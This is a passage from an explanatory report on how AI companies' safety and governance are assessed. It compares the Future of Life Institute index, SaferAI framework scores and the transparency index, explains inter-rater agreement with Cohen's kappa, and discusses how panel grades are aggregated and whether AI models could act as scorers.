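A team whose most trained member had taken nine courses would record about one more violation than a team whose most trained member had taken two. The courses taught specific skills, such as interpreting national labour law and spotting payroll records that managers had doctored. Training from the brands, or in the rules of a certification scheme, had no detectable effect. The data are less informative about degrees, because nearly all the auditors had a bachelor's degree and 87% of the teams had nobody with a master's.

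Short and colleagues treat a higher count of violations as a sign of a better audit. They have some reason to, since auditors in this industry have missed serious dangers. In 2012, a factory in Pakistan received a certificate for its working conditions weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits. But the researchers had no independent record of what was wrong in each of their 5,819 factories. A team could record more violations because it noticed more, because it was stricter about borderline cases, or because it recorded more violations that didn't exist. The count also gives a blocked exit the same weight as a poorly stocked first-aid box.

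The finding about women fits both explanations. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women and spoke more openly to other women, which would mean that teams with women were discovering real violations. The researchers also cite evidence that women in bureaucracies apply rules more strictly than men do, which would mean that the same factory got a harsher report from those teams. Both may be true, and the study can't determine how much each contributes to the difference.

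As with factories, findings about AI companies probably depend partly on who is sent to assess them, and practical training in auditing may matter more than another degree. An equivalent course for AI assessors might teach them to recognise a backdated approval or a test run on the wrong version of a model. The percentages don't transfer, because factory auditors walked around the building and ticked yes or no against rules they interpreted the same way in every country, while people who assess AI companies often work from a desk and disagree about what the rules should be. There are also far too few frontier developers for a study of this size. Noticing a locked fire exit takes no specialist knowledge, so the weak result for graduate degrees among factory auditors doesn't imply that a test for biological weapons can do without a biologist.

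### Two verdicts on Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic came first of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, with a C+ and a score of 2.66 out of 4.3. It led in five of the six categories. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which contains the sentence "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had organised the statement. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible.

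Both verdicts can be right, because coming first is a comparison with other companies, while "not safe" is a judgment against some standard of acceptable risk. The institute itself had observed that even the strongest companies fell far short of adequate safety, and its panel gave Anthropic a B for governance but only a D+ for its readiness to control far more powerful AI. The signatories didn't claim that Anthropic was worse than its competitors, and wrote that its rivals were racing too. They singled it out because it presents itself as the safe one.

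The two groups also made some of the same complaints. Several of the institute's reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signatories accuse Anthropic of the same race. Both groups criticised the company for weakening its safety pledges, in particular its promise to pause development on its own if the risks grew too great. Some people are also connected to both groups. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal, sat on the index's panel and signed the statement. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who chair and run the institute that publishes the index, also signed. The Center for AI Safety had also supplied some of the model tests that the index uses. The shared complaints therefore don't independently confirm each other, though the overlap suggests that a well-informed person can hold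 both views.

The statement is hardly a governance assessment in the sense used here, because it has no indicators, scores or comparison with other companies. Its signatories endorsed a paragraph that somebody else may have drafted. They include novelists and several eminent mathematicians, but the prizes they have won are not evidence that they know how Anthropic approves a release. Parts of the paragraph can be judged without such knowledge. Anyone can compare two versions of a safety policy and see whether a promise has been removed. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic lobbied for regulation that served its own interests, but public records and a lobbying specialist could help settle that. How much risk a company may impose on everyone else is a moral and political question, so a novelist is as entitled to a view on it as an engineer.

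Some disagreement remains. Anthropic earned credit in the index for its detailed safety framework and its openness, while the signatories see its reputation for safety as branding that it uses to attract investors and staff. Whether a published framework is evidence of care or a piece of marketing depends on what happens inside Anthropic when the framework becomes inconvenient. Neither the index's panel nor the signatories as a group had enough access to see this, but a level 2 audit might reveal it.

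An investor would therefore be wrong to infer that the company is safe because the index ranked it first, or that it is worse than OpenAI because the statement called it "not safe".

### The case for specialists and the case against

The argument for specialists is that laypeople can't see certain mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" contests, in which a model hunts for hidden pieces of text by breaking into practice systems. A high score might mean that the model could attack a real network, or only that it is good at puzzles. Someone who has never attacked a network would struggle to tell which. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit teams to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with additional specialists for subjects such as biological weapons.

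However, experts bring their field's priorities along with its knowledge. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI specialist at the AI Now Institute, thinks that Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes since its first safety policy. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that the company has neglected the harm that present systems can do, including through ordinary chatbot errors. A panel that shared her concerns might grade the company quite differently from a panel of people who study human extinction, even if it made no factual mistakes. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its panellists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. Its decision to give existential safety a separate category also affected the grades before any expert read the evidence, and it acknowledges that leading governance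 frameworks don't explicitly address strategy for existential risk.

Companies make this objection too, and they stand to benefit from it. Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the approach penalises open-source efforts. Mistral lets customers download its models and add their own controls. The complaint is partly fair for one indicator, which rewards companies for preventing users from training a model's safeguards away, because a company that hands over the whole model can hardly do that. The complaint is much weaker against the institute's main advice to Mistral, which was to publish a safety framework and explain its governance, because Mistral could do both and still give its models away.

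The usual remedy is a mixed team. Brundage and colleagues suggest either a lead auditor with subcontractors or a consortium, in which a large accounting or consulting firm might join AI specialists. They also want the lead auditor to see the results of any security audit the company commissions separately, which would reduce the risk that neither auditor checks for data poisoning. The factory study offers little direct support for mixing professions, because its mixed teams combined men and women who did the same job. Those teams also showed no statistically significant increase in recorded violations over all-women teams.

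Mixing professions should help most with factual blind spots, but only if the specialists read one another's work. At Larkfield, the lawyer knew that the committee had no power over internal use, and the researcher knew why internal use was dangerous. If each had sent a separate chapter to a lead auditor who understood neither field, the auditor could have included both facts in the final report without noticing the problem.

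Differences in priorities are harder to resolve. A cybersecurity expert and a child-safety campaigner may agree on every fact about Larkfield and still disagree about which facts matter most. Averaging their grades produces a result neither believes in, and a lead auditor who decides privately replaces their priorities with her own. It would be more useful to publish separate findings on each risk, along with the weights behind any overall grade, so that a reader who cares mainly about one risk can recalculate the grade.

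## How far different evaluators agree

When two evaluators score the same company from the same evidence, an organiser can count how many of their marks match. This count is easy to overrate, because two people scoring at random would also agree on many of them.

### Allowing for chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the improvement over chance that the evaluators achieved, divided by the largest improvement they could have achieved:

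κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching marks, and pₑ is the share that chance would produce, given how often each evaluator says yes. Kappa is 1 if the evaluators match on everything and 0 if they match only as often as chance would produce.

Suppose two evaluators each answer yes or no to 100 indicators about Larkfield. They agree on 80, and each says yes to 50. If they had answered at random at that rate, both would have said yes to 25 indicators (0.5 × 0.5) and no to another 25, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

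A second pair of evaluators scores 100 harder indicators. Each answers yes on ten, and they agree on 90. By chance, they would be expected to agree on a proportion of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 5 |
| Both say no | 40 | 85 |
| One says yes, the other no | 20 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 90% |
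| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The second pair agrees more often overall but is less reliable in the cases that matter, when one evaluator credits Larkfield with a good practice. In those cases, the other evaluator does the same 80% of the time in the first pair but only half the time in the second.

AI governance assessments often include indicators that nearly every company fails. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies and gave none more than 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. On an indicator like that, an evaluator who answers "no" every time without opening a document will mostly agree with a careful colleague. If the colleague answers "yes" in 10 of 100 cases, the two will agree on 90%, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will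 be zero.

When yes is rare, a single verdict can shift kappa a lot. If the second pair had shared six yeses instead of five, their kappa would have been 0.56 instead of 0.44, while one more shared yes would have moved the first pair only from 0.60 to 0.64. If both evaluators say no to everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. An organiser should therefore publish the number of disputed yeses beside the kappa. For scales with more steps, such as the five-point ones that hackathon volunteers may use, a weighted kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

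*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents ask before they act, has an extreme case of high raw agreement with a low kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Two reviewers judged whether 200 of the agents' actions were correct and gave the same answer 95.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.17. One reviewer had marked 197 actions correct and the other 192, and they never agreed on any other label for an action. The researchers decided not to rely on the correctness label. The same reviewers agreed more on whether an action was safe, with 98.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.79.

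### Two scorers and the White House commitments

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and research into social risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had kept them. They broke the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, using the White House's wording, which gave 480 company-indicator pairs. Two of the four authors scored every pair separately and had to supply a source and a quotation for each score. They used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024.

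The two scorers agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but statisticians usually reserve that term for a kappa above 0.6. In the final scores, companies got a yes on about 53% of the indicators. If both scorers said yes about that often, chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, and kappa would be roughly 0.51, which most textbooks call moderate.

That leaves 117 disputed marks, or about seven per company on average. Each mark is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. A different decision on two or three marks could have reordered these four, but it would not have brought Apple, which came last with four, close to them.

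Wang and colleagues say the disagreements arose mainly because the commitments were ambiguous, both in their wording and in how they applied to a particular company, and because some companies documented their practices in much more detail than others. One commitment, for example, was to empower "trust and safety teams", with no indication of what would count. They eventually required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, a standard that only Google and Inflection met.

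The indicator on protecting children was at least as difficult. Meta received the mark because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The scoring rule was to give credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something contradictory. This rule helps two scorers reach the same mark, but a parent might still disagree with it.

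All four authors discussed each disputed mark until they settled on one, and they made the criteria more specific as they went. They also published the justification for every final mark, so outsiders can challenge any of the marks. A new pair of scorers would probably agree more often if they started with the finished criteria. This is worth testing, because it would show whether the criteria work for people who did not help write them.

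### When companies answer back

Wang and colleagues based their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and two of them, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on the index. The index's scorers have to settle disagreements with the companies as well as with one another. For the first edition in 2023, the team scored ten companies from public information and sent them the results so they could rebut them. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, and 14 did.

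The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58 out of 100 between 2023 and 2024, while the indicators stayed the same. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, attribute much of the increase to new company reports, which disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For three of the developers, this information supplied about half the points. Someone who scored the same companies without those reports would have given very different marks, however carefully they applied the criteria.

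The newest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from December 2025, covers 13 companies and has stricter indicators. The average score fell to 41. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The team had to compile the evidence itself for six companies (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI).

Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend a good deal on how much effort companies put in. That is probably right, although, as with the Future of Life Institute's survey, open companies may also be more willing to answer. Mistral and Anthropic both wrote their own reports in 2024 but let the team write them in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by only five. Meta's score fell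 by 29 points even though it wrote its own report in 2025.

Companies' replies are also likely to correct only the mistakes that lowered their scores. Larkfield's policy staff will object if a scorer overlooks a document that would earn a point, but they have no reason to object if the scorer misreads one in Larkfield's favour. If only some companies reply, their corrections make the comparison between companies less fair, even if they make individual scores more accurate. The index team tried to reduce the problem by using an AI agent to look for documents about the six companies that the team might have missed.

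### Two sets of scores for the same safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. Two groups have scored these frameworks using closely related materials. SaferAI published percentage ratings in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Stelling and colleagues, who did the work at SaferAI, later published the full method and results. For the Future of Life Institute's index, the institute's own panel grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and drawing on its evidence.

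Five companies have a published framework and appear in both:

| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Index grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

It makes sense to compare how SaferAI and the panel rank the companies, but not SaferAI's 34% with the panel's B-, because the two scales have different standards. SaferAI measures companies against an ideal derived from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and a company that adopted all its competitors' best practices would still score only 51%. The panel's letters follow the American grade-point system, in which a B- is worth 2.7 out of 4.3.

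The order is the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Only one percentage point separates them in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues noticed that other ratings also put Google DeepMind ahead, including AI Lab Watch, which gave it 20% and Meta 5%. They explain that they scored only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while other evaluators also counted safety research and technical documentation. Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

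This explains the gap with AI Lab Watch better than the gap with the index's panel, which graded safety research under a separate heading. The panel may have weighted the parts of a framework differently, since the institute let each reviewer choose the weights. It may also have considered more than the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published one, but each received a D-, only a notch below xAI, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

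The assessments also cover different periods. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, while the panel used evidence up to June 2026. By then, Anthropic had replaced that framework with the February 2026 version, which weakened its promise to pause, and Google DeepMind and Meta had updated theirs. Because the documents, weights and scorers all changed, the swap can't be attributed to the scorers alone. SaferAI's updated ratings from July 2026 would make a fairer comparison with the panel's grades. In a 2025 newsletter, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in both its own index and SaferAI's ratings from that summer.

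Readers can't calculate a kappa for either exercise from what was published. The institute keeps individual panellists' grades confidential. At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three parts of each framework and a second scored the part on governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements were left. People who see a colleague's score before choosing their own tend to stay close to it, so separate scoring would probably have shown more disagreement. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable evaluators could differ over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They did publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, and another team could score the same frameworks without first looking at those scores.

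### What to include, how to measure it and how to weight it

Investors have dealt with conflicting ratings of companies for much longer. Several agencies sell ratings of how well companies handle environmental, social and governance matters, and fund managers use them to choose shares. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ratings of six such agencies and found correlations between pairs of agencies from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. A correlation of 1 means that two agencies' ratings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that one agency's rating is no help in predicting the other's.

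The three economists then sorted the indicators of all six agencies into common categories, which let them divide the disagreement by its source:

| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies use different indicators for the same thing | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies include different things | 38% |
| Weight | Agencies attach different importance to the same things | 6% |

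Labour practices are an example of a measurement problem. One agency might judge them by how many workers leave each year, and another by how many take the company to court. The study also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to give it better marks in individual categories. Similarly, someone who already admires Larkfield may read an ambiguous sentence in its safety policy more kindly.

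No published study appears to have analysed AI ratings in a comparable way, but examples of all three kinds of disagreement are easy to find. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 transparency index, the highest score in the index's history, but 53% in the White House study, where it came seventh. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both projects, and both projects relied on companies' disclosures, so the evaluators' outlook is unlikely to explain much of the contrast. The projects covered different periods, but they also differed in scope. About a third of the transparency indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, which the White House commitments barely touch. IBM scored zero on the commitment to protect model weights, which accounted for three of the White House study's 30 indicators.

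Evaluators who agree on what matters may still measure it differently. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents, but the later ones used only its framework. In a 2022 research paper, Anthropic described open-ended attempts to find faults in its models. Stelling and colleagues weren't sure whether such a paper showed a lasting practice or an experiment that the company had since dropped. An evaluator who accepts the paper as evidence may give a different mark from one who insists on a written commitment, even if both care equally about the practice.

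Weights matter most when companies are nearly level. SaferAI counts four parts of a framework equally, and Anthropic leads OpenAI by a single point. A modest change would reverse the order:

| Part of the framework | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% |
| Overall, with equal weights | 34% | 33% |
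| Overall, if the first two parts count for 30% each and the others for 20% | 32.1% | 32.6% |

No plausible weights would put xAI ahead of Anthropic, because xAI scores lower on three parts and the same on the fourth. If AI ratings resemble sustainability ratings, publishing the weights will help readers judge close rankings but won't remove most of the disagreement. To do that, evaluators would have to define what counts as evidence for each indicator, as Wang and colleagues eventually did.

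### Whether AI models could replace human scorers

An AI model can read a company's documents in minutes and apply the same instructions to all of them, which makes it an attractive substitute for two human researchers. AI already helps researchers find information. Wang and colleagues used an AI search service to find documents and then checked the sources themselves. Wan and colleagues found that AI agents improved their search for information on companies' practices, but people still reviewed every item the agents retrieved.

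Scoring may be harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The test didn't involve companies, but it is useful here because the researchers had to judge without an answer key, as evaluators of a company's governance often do.

In a study by Baig and colleagues, ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The study compared each person's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the conversation. Before the discussions, these preferences matched 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

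Discussion alone did not improve agreement between pairs. After the discussions, agreement with the other pair was 49%, and it rose to 68% only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. That figure comes from only 65 comparisons, so it is imprecise. Still, it should worry anyone who settles disputed scores by discussion, because two people may come to agree with each other without getting any closer to what another pair would have concluded.

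For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time, a kappa of about 0.54. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 barely beat chance, and the other models didn't clearly beat it.

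Some of the models' mistakes would also matter in a governance assessment. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points, so an organiser who used a model to compare two companies would need to run every comparison in both orders. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. This tendency might benefit a company that wrote its safety policy to echo the wording of the indicators.

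The low scores may have other explanations. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that the human researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 had written out little reasoning and had no web search. The researchers and the model may both have lacked the time or information to form a considered opinion. A model could also have good reasons to disagree with ten researchers, and the test would count every such disagreement as an error.

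Evaluators agree much more readily on narrow questions. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how well AI systems for robots and similar machines recognise danger, two experts checked specific points, such as whether an answer had identified the source of the risk. Their kappas ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. Of the AI models that did the same checks, GPT-5 came closest to the experts' agreed answers. A model might therefore be a good choice for checking whether Larkfield's whistleblowing policy names an anonymous channel, but a poor one for judging whether its board takes risk seriously. Many copies of one model would not solve this problem, because they would share most of its errors.

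### Professional background

None of these studies isolates the effect of professional background on agreement. The White House scorers were co-authors who developed the criteria together, and SaferAI's scorers belonged to one organisation. The Future of Life Institute's panel mixes machine-learning professors with governance specialists, but the panellists chose their own weights and did not all grade the same subjects. Even if the institute published every grade, a reader couldn't tell whether two panellists disagreed because of their training, their weights or their politics.

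TASTE suggests that evaluators who share a background do not necessarily agree. All ten of its researchers did practical work on AI safety, but at first they agreed with one another barely more often than they would have by chance. TASTE included no second profession for comparison, so it doesn't show whether lawyers, for example, would have agreed more or less often.

A direct test of whether profession affects verdicts would need several lawyers and several engineers to score the same companies independently, using the same evidence and criteria. If two lawyers usually agreed more, as measured by kappa, than a lawyer and an engineer, profession would be a likely cause. With only one evaluator from each profession, an unusually severe lawyer could produce the whole difference. The test would also need different kinds of indicators, since lawyers and engineers may agree on whether a company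 has published a policy but disagree on whether the policy would stop a dangerous release.

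## How an expert panel's grades become one score

The Future of Life Institute publishes only the averages of its reviewers' grades in its AI Safety Index. But it describes its method in enough detail for readers to work out how much one reviewer, or a mistake shared by several reviewers, could affect an average.

### From 37 indicators to one number

For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute sorted 37 indicators into six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Its staff emailed nine companies a 35-question survey in April, collected public evidence until 3 June, and sent the results to seven reviewers the same day. The evidence came in one grading sheet per domain, containing each indicator's definition, the reason it matters and an account of what each company has done. Some accounts are much longer than others. On tests for biological and chemical weapons, the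 entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 covers several kinds of test, including one with nine biologists and two chemists, while the entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain only the words "Not Mentioned".

Each reviewer gave a company one letter grade for each domain, rather than for each of the 37 indicators, and decided how much each indicator should count. The sheets included a grading scale based on absolute standards, but two reviewers who read the evidence the same way could still give different grades. Suppose both think Larkfield deserves a B (3.0) for its legal structure and a D (1.0) on each of the three whistleblowing indicators that make up the rest of the governance domain. A reviewer who weights all four equally arrives at 1.5, between a D+ and a C-. One who gives legal structure 70% of the weight arrives at 2.4, just above a C+.

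The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight, although information sharing has ten indicators and governance has four. If reviewers also weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each governance indicator would make up 1/24 of the overall score and each information-sharing indicator 1/60. Whistleblowing would make up 1/8 of the score, even if no reviewer thought it deserved that much.

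Finally, the institute converts the averages back to letter grades, apparently by rounding down. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ and OpenAI's 2.28 became a C. A D- is worth 0.7, so xAI's 0.65 became an F. Rounding to the nearest grade would have raised all three companies by one step. Anthropic would then have received a B-, and eWeek could not have reported that no major lab scored above a C+. The institute seems to have rounded OpenAI's score inconsistently, since its table gives the company a C while a sentence below gives it a C+.

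Rounding also hides why some companies rank above others. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance (a D- against an F), yet Z.ai ranks higher, with 0.88 against 0.87. Z.ai must have had higher averages in some of the domains where their letters match, but the published table doesn't show which.

### The panel's professions

Five of the seven reviewers are AI researchers at universities: Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Sharon Li at Wisconsin-Madison, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj in Montreal, and Yi Zeng in Beijing. Krueger was also a founding research director at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Zeng runs an institute for AI safety and governance. Robert Trager directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford and specialises in international governance and the design of institutions. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns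 for AI regulation.

None of the panellists' published biographies mentions a career in law, accounting, information security or biology, or experience of running a hazardous plant. These biographies are short and may omit relevant experience, and Trager's work on regulation probably covers some of what a lawyer would know. Still, the panel had to grade tests for biological weapons and the legal structures of nine companies, apparently without a biologist or a practising corporate lawyer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its panel can't cover every relevant field.

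Part of the explanation is how the Future of Life Institute recruits. For the first edition, in 2024, it favoured academics over people from industry to reduce conflicts of interest, and the reviewers volunteered. This policy excludes people with a financial reason to flatter a company, but it also excludes most of those who have approved a model's release or audited a developer's records. The institute could also recruit from other professions, such as retired nuclear inspectors, who would have no obvious ties to AI companies.

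The reviewers may also have similar opinions. Axios pointed out that several of them, including Russell, Krueger and Maharaj, share significant concerns about advanced AI. These concerns may well be justified, and people who study a danger for years often come to take it seriously. But a panel that thought catastrophe unlikely might have given higher grades for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling far more powerful AI. Six of the nine companies received an F in that domain.

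Russell, Krueger, Maharaj and Revanur have served on all four panels since 2024. This continuity makes the editions easier to compare, but a mistake all four make could persist from one edition to the next.

### How much one reviewer matters

The institute assigned reviewers to domains that suited their expertise, but its account of the grading doesn't include the number of reviewers for each domain. The table shows how much scores change when one reviewer changes a company's grade in one domain by a full letter, such as from a C to a B.

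| Reviewers in the domain | Change in the domain score | Change in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27. If each domain has three reviewers, one reviewer would have to raise Google DeepMind by a full letter in five domains to reverse their order, or in three domains if the reviewer also lowered OpenAI by a full letter in each. One reviewer's ordinary hesitation between two grades therefore can't explain OpenAI's lead.

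Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01, so the two companies are effectively tied. If one of the three reviewers in a single domain had given Alibaba Cloud a D+ instead of a D, its overall score would have risen by nearly 0.02, enough to put it ahead.

A reviewer who is equally strict with every company doesn't affect the ranking, because the Future of Life Institute asks reviewers to grade every company in their domains. But strictness does affect the letter grades, and it makes editions harder to compare. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions because its score dropped by 0.03 from the 2.31 published in December. In the same period, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel, Trager joined, and the institute added indicators on military work and major safety incidents. Any of these changes could have lowered OpenAI's score by 0.03 without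 its safety practices getting worse.

Larger changes are more informative. xAI dropped by 0.52 and DeepSeek by 0.55, while Anthropic dropped by only 0.01, so the new panel can't simply have been harsher on everyone. If one reviewer out of three had marked a company a full letter lower in all six domains, its score would have fallen by 0.33, which is too little to explain either drop. For xAI, part of the reason may be that it didn't return the survey, although it had for the previous edition.

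### Why seven reviewers may be worth fewer

Averaging grades helps less when reviewers make similar mistakes. Let *s* be the typical size of one reviewer's error (its standard deviation), and let *r* be the correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated.

To find the error in the average of *n* grades, start with their sum. Its variance, or squared typical error, contains *s*² once for each reviewer and *rs*² once for each ordered pair of reviewers, which makes *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*². Dividing the sum by *n* to get an average divides the variance by *n*²:

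variance of the average = *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose a reviewer's grade is typically wrong by 0.6, the distance from a C- to a C+. Nobody outside the institute can check this figure, but it seems plausible for such broad questions.

| Reviewers | Standard error if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.3 | If *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
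| 3 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

If the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.3, 30% of the variance in each reviewer's error comes from a mistake that the whole panel shares. The average grade from seven such reviewers is only as precise as the average from two and a half reviewers with unrelated errors. Adding another 93 reviewers would reduce the standard error only from 0.38 to 0.33, because averaging does not remove the shared mistake.

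The grading sheets are a likely source of such mistakes, since every reviewer in a domain relies on the same one. The sheets also contain arguments. In the risk assessment sheet, the staff write that firms risk adding to unmanaged weaknesses in society if they don't test for dangerous capabilities. This view is reasonable, but every reviewer in the domain reads it just before grading. Reviewers can use their own knowledge and may catch some errors, but a professor can't realistically recheck 37 indicators for nine companies.

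Similar training can also raise *r*. Five of the seven reviewers are AI researchers, and they may all give a company the benefit of the doubt about who can stop a release because its tests are excellent.

These errors also affect the overall scores. If errors are unrelated from one domain to the next, averaging six domains reduces a standard error of 0.38 to about 0.15. The standard error of the gap between two companies would then be about 0.22, and two equally good companies would end up at least 0.27 apart roughly one time in five. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is some evidence that it did better, but not strong evidence. The evidence is weaker still if reviewers who overrate a company in one domain tend to overrate it in the others. It is stronger if some of the error affects both companies equally, because that part cancels out in the comparison.

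A judge's general impression of a product can influence scores that are meant to be separate. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) describe how a bank choosing software had a panel watch vendors demonstrate ten platforms for building AI agents and score each on nine qualities, such as memory and ease of use. Eight of the nine had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the total. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of scores moves together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98. Ali and colleagues attribute this mainly to a halo effect, in which a good demonstration raised every score, and conclude that the panel had measured about one and a half qualities instead of nine.

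The bank's panel included developers, software architects, subject specialists and business staff, so a mix of professions did not prevent the problem. All of them had watched the same demonstrations. The evidence for a halo effect is indirect, because a good platform may really be good at most things, and the bank hadn't kept the individual scores that would have shown how far the panel agreed. Ali and colleagues recommend asking for separate evidence on each quality and scoring each one in a different session or with a different group of specialists. The AI Safety Index partly does this by assigning reviewers to domains.

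The bank's scores fell into three tiers, with nearly 19 points out of 90 between the first and second. When Ali and colleagues tried two other sets of weights, some platforms changed places within a tier, but none moved to another tier. Readers of the index can likewise trust the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta (0.69) more than the order of the bottom five companies.

### Whether diverse groups judge better

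Scott Page, a social scientist, is known for two mathematical arguments that diversity helps groups. He explained the simpler one, the diversity prediction theorem, in *The Difference* (2007). It applies to any set of numerical estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − average squared distance of the individuals from their average

Page calls the last term diversity. For a given level of individual accuracy, a group whose estimates are more spread out has a more accurate average, because more of its members' errors cancel.

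The theorem is always true, but it's easy to misuse. Suppose Larkfield deserves a 2. Three reviewers who all give it a 3 have an average squared error of 1 and no diversity, so the squared error of their average is 1. Another three give it 2, 3 and 4. Their diversity is 0.67, but their average squared error has risen to 1.67, so their average is as wrong as the first panel's. A third panel gives it 1, 2 and 3, which has the same spread as the second panel's grades but averages to the correct 2. A reader who sees only the spread can't distinguish the second panel from the third.

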